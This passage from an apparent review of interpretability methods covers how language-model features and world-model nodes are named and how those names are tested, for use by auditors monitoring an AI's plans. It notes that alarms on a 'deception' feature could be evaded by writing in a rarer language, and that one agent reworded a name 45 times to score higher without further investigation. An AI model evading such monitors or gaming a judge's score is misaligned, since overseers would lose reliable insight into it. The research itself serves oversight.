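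Applying the method to a brain-like world model would be harder still, because the method relies on the later layers of a network that already generates text. Meng and colleagues did use the 27-billion-parameter model to name features of smaller models. They ran the same text through both models and fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's. For the one-billion-parameter model, the names from the larger model were slightly better than those from the small model's own trained version. For the four-billion-parameter model they were worse, at 32.1% against 39.4% on the larger strictly filtered set. The researchers could match the models' activity word by word because the models belonged to the same family and divided text into the same units. This matching would not be possible with a system that learned from video and touch.

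### Describing the activity at one word

Another approach does without named states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe another's activity at a given word, and a third to recover the activity from the description. Researchers had previously trained models to answer questions about activity, but this needs cases where the right answer is known. Here the original activity serves as the answer. If h is the activity, the first model (the verbalizer) writes a text z, the second (the reconstructor) reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ, and training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The team reports the share of the variation in h that the estimate captures:

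1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

The reconstructor would score 0 if it always guessed the mean and 1 if it were perfect. The verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but without further training the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both on summaries of the text up to the word in question, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good estimates, then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

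This arrangement doesn't require the text to be true, or even to mean what it appears to mean. The two models could develop a private code in which, for instance, the order of the paragraphs carried information. To check for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them on. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

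A bigger problem was that the descriptions often contained false claims. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. False claims did not become rarer as the reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify individual errors.

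All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. The researchers needed other evidence for claims about what the model is thinking. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian long before that, even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

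In another test, a model completing a rhyme was apparently planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, edited related words such as "carrot" to match, and converted both versions back into activity. Adding the difference between the results to the model's own activity changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something the model used, although some of the new endings made little sense.

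Such a description might be more useful than a list of names to an auditor reading a plan, because it can express how concepts relate. However, the auditor cannot use it to find every state that concerns poison, because there is no description to search until the relevant thought occurs. A description can also be wrong in more ways than a short name.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, returns single words instead of sentences. It uses a fixed linear map for each layer, calculated by averaging the model's sensitivity to small changes over many positions in text. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a version that first sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. Because the J-lens returns only single words, its output can't contain a made-up quotation, but the reader has to work out how the words fit together.

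Anthropic now has a practical reason to develop such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. The company already bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

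### Cell types

Nobody knows the right name for most features, so the accuracy of these methods is hard to judge. It is easier to check in cell biology, where experts have already named many learned states. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes each cell is using, and a program groups cells with similar measurements into clusters. An expert then names each cluster by comparing its most distinctive genes with those known to mark particular cell types.

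Hou and Ji (2024), in *Assessing GPT-4 for cell type annotation in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to name cell clusters from their marker genes. They gave the model the tissue and listed each cluster's marker genes on a separate line, asked only for the name of the cell type, and warned that some clusters could be mixtures. Ten genes per cluster worked best. They compared the answers with experts' names in ten datasets from five species, scoring a full match 1, a match only in broad cell type 0.5, and anything else 0.

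In most studies and tissues, GPT-4's name matched the expert's fully or partly for over 75% of the cell types. Full matches were more common for major types, such as T cells, than for their subtypes. They were also more common when the genes came from the published literature than in the more realistic test, where a program picked them from the data. Some of the datasets appeared before GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so that data may have included the experts' answers.

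Not every mismatch was GPT-4's mistake. Experts had named some clusters "stromal cells", a broad term for the cells of supporting tissue, where GPT-4 wrote "fibroblasts" or "osteoblasts". Hou and Ji checked these clusters for collagen genes. Fibroblasts and osteoblasts use the genes for type I collagen, while cartilage cells, which are also stromal, use those for type II. The type I genes were far more active in these clusters, so GPT-4 was justified in ruling out cartilage cells, though the check can't tell fibroblasts from osteoblasts. The scoring rules gave each of these narrower names only half a point.

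GPT-4 gave the same name to the same genes 85% of the time. In Hou and Ji's tests, it distinguished marker lists for known cell types from lists of ten random human genes with 99% accuracy. It was 93% accurate at distinguishing lists for one cell type from lists that combined the markers of two, which is encouraging for spotting mixed states.

In *GPTBioInsightor*, Huang, Šabanović and colleagues (2026) tested a newer tool on the same datasets. It first lists the cell types that are plausible for the tissue and disease, then weighs the genes and the biological processes they take part in, and ranks its candidates. A proposed name loses points if the cells in the cluster use genes that this cell type should not. With GPT-4o, the tool had a higher average score than Hou and Ji's original method and three older programs. But it proposes three names for each cluster, and the researchers counted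 whichever matched best. If a tool's first choice were right for 60 clusters in 100 and its second or third for another 15, this rule would credit it with 75. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the tool's first choices are better than GPT-4's single answers.

Huang and colleagues also describe a pancreatic tumour study in which the original researchers called one cluster "ductal 2". A later DNA analysis showed that these cells were cancerous, and the tool labelled them cancer cells from the start. But the study dates from 2019 and the tool's language model from 2024, so the answer may have been in the model's training data.

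### Clusters of scientific papers

In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 papers from each of four fields and sorted each field into roughly 100 clusters. To name each cluster, they gave ChatGPT its 12 most distinctive phrases, its three most common journals and the titles of its three most cited papers. A program rejected any name that was too long, already in use, or closer in meaning to another cluster than to its own. ChatGPT then tried again, with the rejected name forbidden, for up to ten rounds.

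To test the names, a reader saw the journals and titles for a cluster and chose among four names, three of which belonged to other clusters in the same field. The readers did the same with simple lists of the 12 phrases. The table gives the share of 50 clusters in each field for which they chose correctly:

| Field | ChatGPT's names | Lists of phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 78% | 70% |
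| Oncology | 82% | 90% |
| Applied and developmental psychology | 82% | 94% |
| Artificial intelligence | 90% | 92% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the names carry information. But the readers were the researchers themselves, and two who judged the same 50 names in plant biology agreed on only 38. Random clusters from the same field are also fairly easy to rule out, as Ying and colleagues found with topic names, so the result is only weak evidence that a name distinguishes a cluster from its nearest neighbours.

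The phrase lists did well partly because readers could match words. For one cluster, they spotted "abscisic" in both the list and two of the titles, which was enough to identify the right answer without understanding plant hormones. ChatGPT's name for that cluster also contained the word but gave a better idea of the subject.

When Murray and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the titles of the most cited papers, it wrote more names that were too vague. These papers were often untypical of their cluster. In one oncology cluster, they didn't mention the heart, although cardiology terms appeared throughout the other papers. Choosing papers by citation count misled the naming model much as choosing the strongest examples misleads it about a feature.

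### What the naming model already knows

The results for cells and papers are the best evidence that language models can name learned states correctly, but both tasks suit them unusually well because the model mainly had to recognise a familiar category from familiar words. GPT-4's training data included a great deal about marker genes, and the correct answers were standard biological terms. Murray and colleagues asked for names that resembled entries in existing classifications.

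If someone replaced every gene name in Hou and Ji's lists with an arbitrary code, such as G4471 for the well-known T cell marker CD3, the lists would distinguish the clusters as well as before, but GPT-4 would have almost no information for naming them. Deep nodes in the world model that Byrnes imagines would present the same difficulty because they link to other unnamed nodes. For nodes close to the sensory input, a language model that accepts images could at least use the camera's images.

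The 99% result on random genes is less reassuring for a world model than it seems. Ten random genes have nothing in common, so they are easy to reject. If the AI formed a concept that people don't have, its examples would belong together, and the naming model would probably name it after the closest human concept.

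## Testing whether a name is right

A name amounts to a prediction of when a state is active, so anyone can test it on inputs that weren't used to choose it. For features, a judge model usually makes the predictions, and a program compares them with the recorded activity. Papers on sparse autoencoders often cite the resulting scores as evidence that their features make sense. But a very poor name can score very well if the test texts are too easy.

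### The main tests

In the table, a silent text is one on which the state is inactive.

| Test | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The judge predicts how active the state is at each word of a text | Correlation between predicted and actual activity; 0 is useless and 1 is perfect |
| Detection | The judge sorts a mixture of active and silent texts | Share of correct answers; guessing gives 50% |
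| Fuzzing | The judge sees texts with some words highlighted and decides whether those words activate the state | Share of correct answers; guessing gives 50% |
| Intervention | A researcher turns the state up or down, and the judge checks whether the output changes as the name implies | Varies between studies |

OpenAI's researchers used simulation in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to make a prediction for every word. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five tests that need less, including detection, fuzzing and a form of intervention. Some researchers report detection and fuzzing results as an AUC, the chance that the judge rates a random active example above a random inactive one, which is 0.5 if the judge is guessing.

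Fuzzing can catch errors that detection misses. Feature 20718, the invented feature from the previous section, is active on the word "expired" in a sentence about aspirin. A judge given the name "medicines" would pick out the right sentence in a detection test, but for the wrong reason. In a fuzzing test, it would look for the highlight on "aspirin" and answer incorrectly.

For intervention, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have a model continue random texts with a feature switched off and then at several strengths. A judge counts how many continuations contain the named concept. If R₀ is the share with the feature off and R is the highest share at any strength, the score is

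(R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if R is below R₀. If a concept appears in 2% of continuations with the feature off and in 19% at the best strength, the score is 0.17/0.98, or about 0.17. That was also the average for the features they tested in Gemma-2 2B, while neurons in the same layer averaged about 0.01. These low scores don't prove that most of the names are wrong. Many names describe only a feature's inputs, and the formula gives no credit to features that suppress a concept.

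### How a poor name can score 96%

Suppose that a state is active on months only when they appear in announcements of events, as in "The festival returns in June". The naming model has called it "months". A detection test uses 50 active texts and 50 silent ones, and the result depends on how the tester chooses the silent texts:

| Silent texts | Active texts recognised | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
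| Chosen at random | 48 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 96% |
| All mention months | 48 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 53% |

The higher score is misleading because half the texts in the test activate the state, a far larger share than in ordinary text. Suppose the 50 active texts came from a collection of 10,000. If the judge wrongly picks out 4% of the other 9,950, as it did in the random sample, it will pick out 398 inactive texts along with the 48 active ones it recognises. The name then has a recall of 0.96 (48 of 50) but a precision of only 0.11 (48 of 446).

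With random silent texts, the score depends almost entirely on recall, so the test can even prefer the worse of two names. For node 4505739, the invented node from earlier sections, the name "poison" had a slightly higher recall than "poison in food or drink" but less than half the precision. A judge that applied both names perfectly would give these average scores:

| Silent inputs | "poison" | "poison in food or drink" |
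|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 89% | 87% |
| All involve poison | 40% | 81% |

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore test names on close negatives, which are sentences that don't activate the feature but are similar to ones that do. A program finds these sentences by measuring similarity. The researchers designed the method because automatic names tend to be too broad, and it exposed biases in existing naming methods. They also build each name from separate components and refine it step by step. For the month state, two components might be "month" and "event announcement".

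Readers can interpret a score on close negatives only if they know how close the negatives were. The 53% in the example would have been higher if only half of the silent texts had mentioned months.

Another way to test precision is to write new texts from the name. Puri and colleagues have a language model do this, then check whether these texts activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. They describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is named "belt". The name does well on existing text because the active examples contain the word, but badly on new text because a model asked to write about belts mostly writes about clothing.

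A name can also have a high simulation score but low recall. Puri and colleagues examined names that other researchers had written for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many names with high simulation scores had low "purity", a measure of whether a neuron's strong activity is limited to inputs that fit its name. The top 10% of neurons by simulation score had even lower purity than the full sample. Choosing names by this score would therefore not have protected an auditor from mixed states.

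Concern about precision predates most of these tools. *Rigorously assessing natural language explanations of neurons* (2023), by Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, measured both kinds of error, using a single threshold for when a neuron counted as active. Puri and colleagues note that test sets for such studies typically contained only 5 to 20 sentences, often with a rigid structure, which suits names about particular words better than names about abstract ideas.

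Abstract names also need the most testing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examined features that had seemed to represent reasoning. The researchers found ways to reword the examples that activated these features most strongly so that the features stayed inactive, and steering with the features barely changed the model's benchmark results. They concluded that such features may track simple cues that tend to accompany reasoning. An auditor who used one to check whether a model was reasoning could be detecting only the connecting phrases it often uses.

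### Careful names with low scores

In a project for the SPAR research programme in autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne used Delphi, EleutherAI's pipeline, to name the first 50 features in a dictionary for Gemma-2 2B, then checked the names by hand. To pass, a name had to cover most of the feature's activity, be short, withstand attempts to disprove it, have clear limits and include any clear effect the feature had on the output.

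Nineteen of the 50 names (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the inputs of features that are better explained by their effect on the next word. Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word name for a feature that responds to times and dates in formal event announcements. Only two were factually wrong. One was "short substrings", for a feature that is active on word fragments ending in "u".

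With a sample of 50, the true failure rate in this dictionary could plausibly be from 26% to 52%. An auditor might also not count the three names that were merely hard to read as failures, which would leave 16.

The more surprising result came from a comparison on 27 features. Expert researchers wrote names after testing their own prompts and steering the model. An agent that could run similar experiments wrote a second set, and Delphi wrote a third. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the automatic names and judged all three sets:

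| Names written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Features on which this set scored best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 13 |

EleutherAI reported in 2024 that names written by language models were similar to those written by people. Parkhamchuk and Payne nevertheless think their experts' names were better, but that the judge could not use them. More than 98% of a feature's activity is weaker than its strongest examples, and the weaker examples are much noisier. A name that covers the weaker examples needs qualifications, which confuse the judge.

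One of their examples supports this explanation. Delphi's name for feature 1, 'The phrase "so far"', scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's name, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every text that contains "so far" fits both names, so a competent judge would recognise at least as many active texts with the expert's name. The expert's name could score lower only through false alarms on the two added phrases, which are surely too rare in random text to account for 38 points. Most of the gap must therefore come from the judge.

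Two other examples suggest different causes. The expert's name for feature 7, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5%. A judge that was guessing would score about 50%, so this judge's errors were systematic. Either the judge misread the name or the name didn't fit the test texts, although the name had done well when people tested it by hand. For feature 11, the expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This name scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. Detection tests only what activates a feature, so even a perfect judge might give a low score to a name that describes what the feature predicts.

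The sample is large enough to show that the gap is real. If the three sets of names had been equally good, the experts would have had the best score on about nine features, and the chance of their having it on one or none would have been about 1 in 4,000. But the features all came from one layer of one small model, so the gap could be much smaller elsewhere. The judge may also have given higher scores to names in its own style. Having people, or a stronger model, judge the same names on the same texts would test the explanation directly.

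Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the scores may be near a ceiling set by the quality of the features. One of their own results counts against this, because a simple script that tried several ways of naming and kept the highest-scoring name beat both Delphi and the agent. However, choosing names by score can easily select ones that suit the judge rather than the feature. The agent had the same problem. It once reworded a name 45 times for a gain of two points without investigating the feature any further.

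### How much the scores vary

The score of a name can also change a great deal when nothing about the feature has changed. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of active examples, the naming model or the wording of the name. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

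reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A reliability of 1 means that every feature keeps its own score whatever changes. At 0, the differences between features are no more stable than chance, and estimates can fall slightly below that. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
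|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Naming model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the name | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Most tests gave fairly stable scores when a name was reworded, but none did when new examples were drawn. On simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random lists would. Some variation between collections of text is legitimate, because a feature may respond to one subject in novels and another in computer code. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is much less convincing.

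The averages showed little of this. Across four collections of text, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Researchers usually report such averages when they compare two dictionaries. Even these comparisons are risky, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the choices in the procedure together affected scores more than the sparse autoencoder's design did. An auditor has a bigger problem, because the verdict on a plan may depend on a few individual names.

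Larger samples should help. Each collection in this study had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens (words or word fragments), so rarer features would have had few active examples. Short tests are also sensitive to chance. A judge that is right about a name 80% of the time can easily score anywhere between 60% and 95% on 20 texts. An auditor should at least repeat the test on a new sample of texts before trusting a name.

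### Features of untrained networks

A name can pass these tests even when the network it came from has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies of these models with random weights, and on versions saved before any training. They used Llama 3.1 70B to name 100 features from each autoencoder and to judge the names.

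The fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the trained network scored higher in the smallest. A control used trained models with a new random code for each occurrence of a word. Names for those features scored close to chance, which shows that the test doesn't pass every name.

The names from the random networks were probably right. An untrained network still passes on some information about which words it received, and a feature can use that information to detect a single word. If a feature is active only on "June", the name "June" is accurate and easy to find. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, features tended to keep responding to only one or a few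 words.

A high average score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has captured what a system learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in randomised ones, but they recommend comparing every set of scores with those from a randomised network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. So all the names in a dictionary could be accurate while the dictionary still omits most of what an auditor is looking for.

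A node in a world model is at less risk of this because the system itself uses the node, but a comparison with an untrained copy would still be useful. If nodes in the untrained copy got equally good names, those names would probably describe the camera images or other raw input rather than anything the system had learned.

### Tests that need no name

A low score may mean that the name is bad, the judge is weak or the state has no clear pattern. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) isolates the last possibility by leaving out the name. It adapts the word-intrusion test, which was used to evaluate topic models. A person or a language model sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

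The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features of a small language model and were right 64% of the time, or 78% when the examples came from the strongest tenth of each feature's activity. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for individual features correlated with the human scores at 0.83, so a language model can do most of the testing.

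They also built a faster version. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program checks whether a new active text is closer to other active texts than to silent ones. The results correlated with the human scores at 0.78, but only after they trained the small model for the task.

Among the tests that use names, fuzzing agreed with the human intruder scores much better than detection did, at 0.77 against 0.48. Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable and detection the most stable, but the studies measured different things, so these results may not conflict. A test's scores can be steady yet have little to do with what people find clear. Averaging enough trials can also make a noisy test informative, and Paulo and Belrose used 100 prompts per feature for the automatic tests. Until someone compares the tests under the same conditions,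 running both is safer than choosing one.

In another experiment, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. So for many features, the weakest examples look different from the strongest, and a name that fits one group may not fit the other.

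The intruder test has the same weakness as detection with random silent texts. A random sentence about something else is easy to pick out from four announcements that mention months. Success shows that the four announcements have something in common, but not whether the state responds to months, to announcements, or only to announcements that mention months.

### New texts like the old ones

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to activate on texts that should activate them. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, but not the feature's name, and asked it to write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

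Sensitivity is close to what this reference calls precision, which is how often a state is active on inputs that fit its name, but sensitivity assumes a perfect name, one that covers texts like the examples and nothing else. The month state might have a sensitivity near 1, because it responds to almost every new announcement that mentions a month, even though the name "months" has a precision of 0.11. Low precision can therefore come from a name that is too broad or from a state that responds erratically, and rewording the name can fix only the first problem.

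Most features did well. Of 1,347 features whose names had scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study as finding poor sensitivity in the majority of interpretable features, but the share is only 6%. That is still a lot for monitoring, because an alarm on one of those features would miss at least half of the cases it was meant to catch, and an auditor couldn't tell this from the feature's high name score.

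To check that the new texts resembled the real examples, people rated 62 of those that had failed to activate their features. They could not tell 79% of these from real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate their features, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the texts. One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, may not activate when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active.

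Tian and colleagues also added automatic names to the prompt, and the new texts activated the features less often. After reading some of them, the team suspected that the names were too general and imprecise. The result is small and preliminary, but it suggests the same fault that close negatives reveal.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. These figures may overstate sensitivity, because the study excluded features that were active on too few texts or that needed a long context. In the million-feature dictionary that the team examined most closely, only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features remained. The study would probably have excluded a feature that represents a rare kind of harm.

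### The same meaning in another language

Testing a name on new texts in the style of the old ones can't show whether it fails on a different kind of input. Karne (2026) tested for such failures in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, using English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one to the other letter by letter without changing the language, wording or meaning.

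Karne took 300 sentences and looked for features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both the English original and a reworded Russian translation. If a feature's name on Neuronpedia described content, such as "musical instruments", the feature should also have been active on the other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it was not:

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, standard translation | Serbian, Latin alphabet | Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet |
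|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

In layer 53, the average for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the figure for reworded English. The order matches how common each form probably is in training data. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian of 6% to 7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%.

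As Karne acknowledges, the comparison with English exaggerates the gap, because a feature entered the study only if it was active on both an English and a Russian version. Karne also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was silent there might have responded to the concept earlier, and a translation may end on a different word. Comparing the two Serbian versions avoids both problems, because their sentences end on the same word and neither version was used to select the features. In layer 53, the features still failed to activate on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one.

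Karne then examined 60 of the Serbian misses by hand. The names fitted the features' strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, so nearly all of them would have passed the usual check. But the named concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature named "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version. If that sentence doesn't involve emergency preparedness, the name correctly predicts that the feature is inactive in Serbian and wrongly predicts the same in English. The miss rates therefore mix the names' poor precision in Serbian with their poor recall in English, and subtracting them from 100% does not give the names' precision.

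Both errors matter to an auditor. Someone trying to avoid an alarm on a "deception" feature could try writing in a rarer language. Another feature might respond to deception in that language, though Karne did not test this, and the auditor would have to find that feature before using it. The equivalent test for a system that learns from cameras and microphones would present the same event in different ways. A node named "poison" should respond when the system sees someone pour poison, hears someone mention it or considers using it.

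### The order of the tests

It makes sense to start with the cheap tests, which need only stored examples, and continue with the states that matter most to the audit:

| Step | Test | What a pass shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the intruder among active inputs | The active inputs have something recognisable in common | What they have in common, or whether the system had to learn it |
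| 2 | Detection and fuzzing with random silent inputs, repeated on a new draw | The name fits most of the inputs that activate the state | Whether the name is too broad |
| 3 | Detection with close negatives | The name also excludes similar inputs on which the state is silent | Whether it works outside this collection |
| 4 | New inputs that fit the name, in several languages or settings | The state responds to the concept in every form tried | Whether it responds in forms nobody tried |
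| 5 | Switch the state on and off | The state can affect behaviour in the way the name implies | Whether the system relies on it in ordinary use |

An auditor should not discard a state because it fails an early step. Seven of the 50 features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined made more sense by their effect on the output. Such a feature may fail the first four steps and pass the fifth. A failure at step 2 may also be the judge's mistake, as it seems to have been with "so far". Before replacing a name that fails there, the auditor should have a person apply it to a few of the same inputs.

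The fourth step will be the hardest for a brain-like system, because nobody can easily stage a hundred situations in which it might consider poisoning someone. A name for node 4505739 could pass all five tests on household scenes and still be wrong in those situations.

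## States that share a name and states with no word for them

The tests in the previous section check one name against one state at a time, so they can't show whether a good name also fits many other states. Some states may also need several names at once, and some may not be described by any existing word.

### A hundred and one features called "plural nouns"

A name collision occurs when several distinct states have the same name. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed the names that researchers had written by hand for 722 features of two small language models, and found only 235 different names. 82% of the features shared a name with at least one other, and 101 were named "plural nouns". Those 101 features came from 18 different places in the two models, and the researchers' notes show that they were not all alike. Some were active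 in algebra or scientific writing, some in several languages, and some predicted particular words such as "are".

The loss can be measured in bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so picking out one of N states takes log₂ N bits. For 722 features, that is 9.50 bits. Someone who has read a name that n features share still needs another log₂ n bits to find the right one. Averaged over all the features, the shortfall is

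Σ (n/N) log₂ n

with one term for each distinct name. "Plural nouns" contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101, or about 0.93 bits, and a name that belongs to only one feature contributes nothing. The total is 2.85 bits, so the names supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed. The reader is left with the equivalent of 2^2.85, or about seven, equally likely features.

Identifying one of the 10 million nodes in Byrnes's example takes 23.3 bits. If people and naming models came up with 100,000 distinct names, a name would provide at most 16.6 bits on average. At best, with every name covering the same number of nodes, each name would be shared by 100 nodes, and picking one of them would take another 6.6 bits. If half the nodes shared only 1,000 of the names, the shortfall would average about 9 bits, as many as it takes to pick one node out of 500.

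McCann's percentages may not be typical. Most of the most common names concern singular and plural forms, so the researchers apparently focused on one small area of grammar, where repeats are likely. A random sample of 722 features would probably contain fewer repeats, but anyone who names a whole dictionary covers every area that densely. The count also treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different names, though they mean nearly the same thing. McCann expects language models to repeat names more than people do, but has not measured this. Naming models often write names longer than the three words typical here, which would make exact repeats rarer but would not necessarily make the names more distinctive.

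### When a number is enough

Every state already has a number and a location that identify it perfectly. McCann warns that a claim about what "a plural nouns feature" does in a model could refer to any of 101 features, but a researcher can prevent this by adding the feature's number. The measure has a weakness, however, because if every name ended in the state's number, the names would supply all 9.50 bits without helping the reader understand the states any better. The mouse syllable name "turn_right_stationary3" is an example of a name made unique by a number.

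A shared name does no harm in some uses. An alarm is attached to a node's number, so a shared name doesn't affect it. An auditor searching for poison wants to find every node that concerns it, and a shared name can make that search easier.

Shared names matter when the auditor has to choose between states or read a plan. Suppose 100 nodes are named "medicine in food". Most concern parents who hide a child's tablet in jam, but one concerns sedating people without their knowledge. A plan containing the sedation node looks the same as one containing any of the others, and the reader can't tell from the node's number what it represents. The auditor also can't tell which of the 100 nodes needs an alarm.

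Two states should have different names when the difference between them could change an audit's verdict, but features that do the same job in neighbouring layers can share a name. McCann accepts that some collisions, where states share a name, may reflect redundancy in the model, but the measure in bits counts these the same way as dangerous ones.

### Scoring a name against its neighbours

To find names that fail to separate similar states, McCann proposes a test called discrimination scoring:

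1. Record which texts in a large collection activate each feature.
2. For the feature under test, find the eight features with the most similar activity. Similarity is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.
3. For each of these neighbours, draw four pairs of texts. In each pair, the first text activates only the feature under test and the second activates only the neighbour.
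4. Give a judge model the name of the feature under test, and have it rate how likely each text is to activate that feature.
5. Calculate the share of pairs in which the first text gets the higher rating. A judge that is guessing scores 0.5.

Node 4505739, the invented node, is active on poisoned and spoiled food. Its nearest neighbour is also active on mould on walls. One pair might consist of rat bait in flour, which activates only node 4505739, and a mouldy bathroom, which activates only the neighbour. The name "things that make people ill" fits both, so the judge can only guess. It would choose correctly with the name "food that a person should not eat", which fits only the flour.

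The test needs 64 ratings per state, or 640 million for 10 million nodes. McCann has not yet tried it on real names. The formula also counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that gave "plural nouns" the same high rating for both texts would score 0, not the 0.5 that McCann intends. Giving half a point for a tie would fix this.

Discrimination scoring also overlaps with existing tests more than McCann suggests. If two states share a name but are active on different inputs, the name has imperfect precision or recall for at least one of them. Detection with close negatives can reveal poor precision. The new test mainly adds a good source of close negatives, the inputs that activate the nearest neighbours. If two states are always active together, there are no pairs to draw, and the auditor has to compare their effects or their links instead.

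McCann's alternative divides a name's detection score by the number of states that share the name, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall below 0.01. This needs no extra judging, but a naming model could avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to the name. Murray and colleagues applied a stricter rule to their clusters of scientific papers, using a program to reject any name already in use. That is practical for 100 clusters, but with millions of states it would push the naming model towards increasingly strange wording.

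### One state with several meanings

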